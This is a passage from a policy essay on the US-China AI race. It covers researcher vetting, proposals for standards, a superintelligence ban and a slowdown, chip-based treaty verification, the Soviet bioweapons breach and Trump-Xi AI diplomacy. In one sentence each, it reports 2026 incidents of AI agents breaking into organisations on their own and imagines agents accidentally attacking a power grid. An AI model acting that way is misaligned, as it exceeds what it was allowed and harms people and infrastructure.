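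Yao does not report that anyone at Anthropic mistreated him or doubted his loyalty. He believes most of his colleagues would disagree with the statement, and he still recommends the company to scientists who are new to AI. His account is good evidence that official wording can help drive away a researcher a leading laboratory wanted to employ, but weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. His undisclosed reasons for leaving may have mattered more. Ten days later he joined Google DeepMind, so the American side kept his skills.

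### The talent that a project would need

The China Initiative is the closest recent test of how official suspicion affects scientists. The Justice Department started it in 2018 to fight economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or affiliations, and several of these cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022. It said an internal review had found no bias in the prosecutions, but that the programme had created a harmful impression of bias.

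*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023), published in PNAS, reports a survey of the scientists affected. Respondents were 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin, all in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities, who answered between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. Yet 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

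These answers show that fear was widespread even among people with secure jobs who wanted to help the United States. They don't measure exactly how many people the China Initiative frightened, because scientists who felt threatened may have been more willing to respond, and anti-Asian violence during the pandemic could also have made people feel unsafe. Using the affiliations on scientific papers, Xie and colleagues found that more Chinese-origin scientists were moving back to China, but better-funded Chinese universities were also attracting them. The survey covered only university scientists, across all the sciences, while most frontier AI research happens in companies.

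The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2022. Among the top fifth of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, seven of the 11 new researchers it named came from China. A project that excluded people of Chinese origin would give up more than a third of the country's leading AI researchers, and some of them could go to work for Chinese laboratories.

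There was an earlier case in 1950, when the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because it suspected him of communism. It kept him under partial house arrest for years before letting him leave in 1955 for China, where he went on to lead the country's missile programme.

However, the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Evidently, many more scientists think about leaving than leave. The finding weakens the prediction of an exodus, but it covers only researchers who were already established, not students who never came. Few of the 100 have worked under the conditions that Aschenbrenner proposes, which could drive away Americans too.

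Advocates can fairly reply that some vetting is unavoidable. Investigators ask staff on any programme with military secrets about foreign relatives, and Beijing's threats against those relatives would be more effective if they did not. Harris and Harris accept that vetting forces a direct trade-off between security and talent. The severity of that trade-off depends on how well investigators can tell spies from everyone else.

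Suppose, for illustration, that a project screens 1,000 Chinese-born researchers, five of whom work for Chinese intelligence. If the screening catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it flags about 54 people, 50 of whom are innocent. A government might still accept those errors if one stolen algorithm could save a rival billions of dollars. But it should count the loss of those 50 researchers as harm to the project, along with the loss of colleagues who leave because of how the 50 were treated.

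A second check on flagged researchers would help more than broader screening. Investigators could look further into each flag, let the researcher answer the evidence, and move people whose cases remained doubtful to less secret work before dismissing anyone. Staff who faced threats from Beijing would also be more likely to report them if they would not lose their jobs for doing so. Rejection rates by country of birth would show whether such rules amounted to an ethnic test in practice, but a secret project would probably classify those figures.

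## Whether the critics' alternatives could work

A government that decides against a national AGI project still has to do something about China. If every alternative would fail once one side cheated, racing might be the least bad choice. Critics have mainly proposed national safety standards, a verified ban on superintelligence, a project or convention shared by many countries, and a negotiated slowdown. These proposals differ most in how much they require from Beijing.

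| Proposal | Who must agree | What needs monitoring | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| National safety standards | Each government on its own, at first | Products and risky development at home | National penalties; later, joint pressure on countries with lax rules |
| Verified ban on superintelligence | The United States and China, then nearly everyone else | Chips, training runs and some research | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
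| Shared project or convention | The founding members, and China if it is to be global | Members' AI projects | Whatever the members write into the agreement |
| Negotiated slowdown | The leading companies and their governments | The pace of development | The other side speeds up again |

### Standards that each country adopts for itself

Tegmark's plan in *The Hopium Wars* requires the least trust. He wants countries to develop "tool AI" at full speed. He defines this as AI that people can control and use to accomplish specific goals. It could discover drugs, drive cars and teach. Today's military AI also counts, since commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons.

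Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards, which would be light for low-risk products and strict for dangerous ones. They could not sell AGI until its makers could quantify the risk, as nuclear regulators require for reactors, where the accepted risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001 per cent a year. The rules would also cover developing AGI, because an uncontrollable system could do damage before anyone sold it.

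Tegmark expects governments to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft. Regulators would then consult one another and harmonise their standards, and Washington and Beijing could jointly press countries with weak rules to adopt similar standards. The analogy works well for products but less well for AGI, because no government expects an unsafe medicine to give it power over its rivals. A government that expects AGI to give it such power has a reason to exempt its own project, unless it also believes that it would lose control of the AGI.

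The United States has taken some steps to control frontier models without any deal with Beijing. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a secret licensing system for frontier models that the Trump administration built and that is compulsory in practice. The administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, the companies in the White House Accord have agreed to deadlines for keeping their promises to hire an auditor (the end of 2026) and set minimum internal controls (a month later).

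None of these measures requires the numerical guarantee that Tegmark wants, but they support his view that even a government that dislikes regulation will start regulating AI for its own reasons. His distinction between tools and AGI is harder to defend after the break-ins of 2026. The agents responsible came from companies that sell general-purpose AI, so a strict test of whether people can control a system might block products that customers already use.

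### A ban on superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence. They don't think arms control could work for AI in general, because military and civilian systems look alike, and both armies and businesses will use AI everywhere. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to tell apart from other AI work, and no economy would depend on it yet.

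A 2023 draft of such an agreement, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, later published its own draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's draft would put the United States and China in charge of a small Executive Council, which could later admit other powers.

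The draft limits AI training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. This is a severe limit, since DeepSeek used about four times the proposed maximum to train R1, the model that made it famous in early 2025. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

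Other countries would have to join too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use sanctions, visa bans and export controls to put pressure on countries that refused to join. As a last resort it would disrupt a forbidden project, so the threat of sabotage that worries opponents of the race would remain.

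Katzke and Futerman think a ban would need little enforcement, because any state that broke it would risk the conflict it wanted to avoid. Their argument holds only for leaders who accept their account of the dangers, and a treaty also has to restrain leaders who don't.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the US lead and many benefits of better AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and perhaps expose secrets to inspectors. They say it would also create some openings for authoritarian control, though fewer than the present course does. They concede that the political will for it does not exist. Their case depends on the view that misaligned AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and someone who doubts this would find the agreement's drawbacks far too great.

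### Shared projects and negotiated slowdowns

Forethought, which was mostly sceptical of merging American laboratories, has also studied international projects. One model it considers is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American share was about 61 per cent at first and fell as other countries joined. A similar AGI project could offer allies part ownership and a vote, which is more than the benefits promised in Amodei's entente.

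Intelsat is a less encouraging precedent for including rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. China might well respond to an American-led AGI consortium in the same way, and the race would then continue between two blocs.

Forethought's William MacAskill considers shared rules in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026). A convention could include China without requiring the two countries to build AI together, but it would have to settle what to monitor and how to punish breaches. The main difficulty is time, because an intelligence explosion might last months, while the first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms took two and a half years to negotiate and the ban on chemical weapons took more than a decade. Governments would need to draft terms in advance, and developers would have to pause while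 delegates negotiated.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) proposes a negotiated slowdown, which is less drastic than a ban. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* and an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies support a similar approach, although the letter did not define how the pacing would work. The Center for American Progress suggests that Washington and Beijing start with an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, and a regular working group.

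It also proposes that both countries publish their research on alignment and control. Publishing could help even if only the United States did it, because Chinese developers might use the results to make their own models safer. But some alignment methods also make models more useful, so publishing them could help a competitor catch up.

A slowdown would be harder to check than a ban. An inspector can establish that a company has trained a forbidden model, but it is much harder to establish that a company has broken a promise to improve its models more slowly. Governments would probably have to turn the promise into something measurable, such as a limit on computing power or a minimum wait between generations of models. Each side could respond to a breach by speeding up again. That threat is credible, but it could end the agreement over a misunderstanding.

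### How inspectors would check

Verification starts with hardware because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would first find existing chips by requiring owners to report them, following sales records, looking for unusual electricity use, and drawing on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies can make them.

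Owners would then have to move large stocks of AI chips into monitored data centres. Outside these sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The next step is to find out what the chips in the monitored sites are doing. Inspectors would first distinguish training new models from inference, which means running finished ones. Initially, they would need continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this monitoring, which would allow fewer inspections and give legitimate users more freedom. Training and inference have become harder to tell apart, because in reinforcement learning a model produces huge numbers of answers during training, which looks a lot like serving customers.

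Inspectors could also demand to visit suspicious undeclared sites. A country could cheat by inventing better algorithms on a few chips, so the draft also restricts some research and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restriction. The United States and China would each gather their own evidence, so neither would have to trust an international agency.

Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to endanger the country inspected. Katzke and Futerman reply that governments could limit this risk by keeping large training clusters away from the data centres that run military AI. This would help with new buildings, but cloud companies often use the same chips for many customers and would have to separate work they now combine.

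Export controls may also make verification harder over time. If they push China to build a complete chip industry of its own, fewer of the world's chips will come from companies that Washington and its allies can watch, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories.

### Hidden chips and better algorithms

The damage a secret cluster could do depends on its size. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table gives estimates, based on that speed, of how long hidden chips would take to reach MIRI's limit and to complete a run a hundred times larger. The estimates exclude the trial runs a developer would need first.

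| Hidden chips | Time to reach the legal limit (10²⁴) | Time for a run of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

The limit of 16 chips therefore makes sense, and inspectors would not have to find every chip. But 10,000 hidden chips would be a serious problem. They would amount to less than 1 per cent of the million or more AI chips that China reportedly added in 2024, and smugglers have already brought in chips that do not appear in accurate records. A site with 10,000 chips would use roughly 15 megawatts, far less than a frontier data centre, and a factory could disguise that power use.

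The longer a secret training run lasts, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If they had a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering the site, a three-year run on 1,000 chips would have about a 2 per cent chance of staying hidden to the end. A four-month run on 10,000 chips would have a chance of about two in three.

Better algorithms make cheating easier. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two thirds every year, after two years the 10,000 chips could do in 13 days what had taken four months. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Scher and colleagues would let the council lower the limits, and would restrict research to slow progress in algorithms. They believed in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that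 advances in AI could weaken it. A year of rapid progress since then has made the plan harder to carry out.

Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty because a few months of secret work might give the cheat a decisive advantage. But the honest side would still have its own chips. With a million H100s in monitored sites, it could in principle repeat the cheat's four-month run in little more than a day, if it knew the same algorithms. Cheating therefore succeeds only if it stays secret until the cheat can dominate its rival or stop it from catching up. For the same reason, however, either country could leave the agreement and start training a forbidden model within days, which would make both nervous in a crisis.

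### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The best precedent for cheating on a ban is the Soviet breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. Soon after signing, it hid a new weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

Without inspections, a country that suspected a violation could only complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

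Critics of the race can answer that the failed treaty had no verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A treaty on AI chips could work similarly, because chips, like missiles, are made in large factories and inspectors can count them.

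Algorithms and model weights are more like germs, because a small team can work on them in an ordinary building and copying them costs almost nothing. The precedent therefore supports controls on hardware much more than restrictions on research, but a ban on superintelligence probably needs both.

Sverdlovsk also showed that suspicion is not enough to enforce a treaty. Even with good evidence, a government has to decide whether to accuse its rival, end the treaty or do nothing, and doing nothing is tempting when relations are otherwise improving. An AI agreement would need to specify what evidence of a violation allows the other side to resume training.

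The Soviet motive offers critics some support. Ken Alibek, a senior official in Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. If this view was common, the Soviet Union acted like a country in a trust dilemma that expects betrayal, and inspections in both countries might have removed one reason for the programme. Inspections would not have helped if Soviet leaders wanted the weapons regardless of what the Americans did.

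### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The diplomatic record begins with a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). The agreement was a useful statement of principle, but neither government had been planning to let a machine make that decision.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Officials held an AI dialogue in September while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

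Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced the first new arrangements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two statements are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's term "Super Intelligence" and Beijing uses "AI".

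The incident channel could be valuable after a year in which AI agents broke into other organisations on their own. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington could tell Beijing at once that it had not ordered the attack. But the channel would only work if the other side answered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

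On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

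This agreement goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military operations. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what counts as a major operation. An officer could also be involved in a decision without having much control over it, for example by approving a machine's recommendation in three seconds.

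Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a notable change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. In Shenzhen he had just declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

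In two years the US and Chinese governments have moved from one sentence about nuclear weapons to regular talks and a promised warning system. They have not agreed to limit any training runs or admit any inspectors. This fits Campbell's (2026) prediction in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, made before the September summit, that narrow cooperation was possible but a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely.

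### Whether strength or restraint should come first

Advocates of a US lead say that Beijing will make real concessions only if it is behind. Aschenbrenner would wait to negotiate until the United States was clearly going to win, while Anthropic thinks a large lead would give Washington leverage in talks. Bessent treats the lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and in September he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

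Critics reply that an attempt to dominate China gives it little reason to negotiate. Before the September dialogue, China's state broadcaster named two conditions for talks in a post. The United States had to separate real security threats from technological competition, and prove that any rules would bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has largely met the second condition through its own restrictions and investigations. It also argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to talk, because the Chinese Communist Party probably fears a rogue AI from a hurried American lab more than one from a Chinese company.

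The events of November partly support each side. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and three days later Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought that fear of further controls was one reason for Xi's unusual warmth. Yet China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures, and the summit brought no major breakthrough. Pressure evidently did not prevent an undemanding agreement, but no one has tested whether it would help or hinder a demanding one, with inspectors in Chinese data centres.

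The Cold War offers evidence on both sides too. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but let the country keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and went on building its own. In 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of arms control talks when NATO began to deploy new missiles in Europe, but four years later, under a new leader, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that abolished such missiles on both sides.

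Aschenbrenner's late offer looks more like the Baruch Plan, because China would have nothing comparable to trade. China would also have to trust an American promise not to interfere once the United States could dominate it. Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment can reassure a state when its survival is at stake, and the winner of the race could break its word with few consequences. If the American advantage were decisive, China might have to accept the offer anyway, as a form of surrender.

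The moderate version of the argument for strength is easier to combine with an agreement. Washington could keep its chip controls for now and offer to relax them in stages, for example by licensing more chips for each group of Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors. Beijing would gain something by being open, and Washington could stop relaxing the controls if the inspections failed. The offer would have to come while China still wanted American chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200s they are allowed to buy, as they try to build their own.
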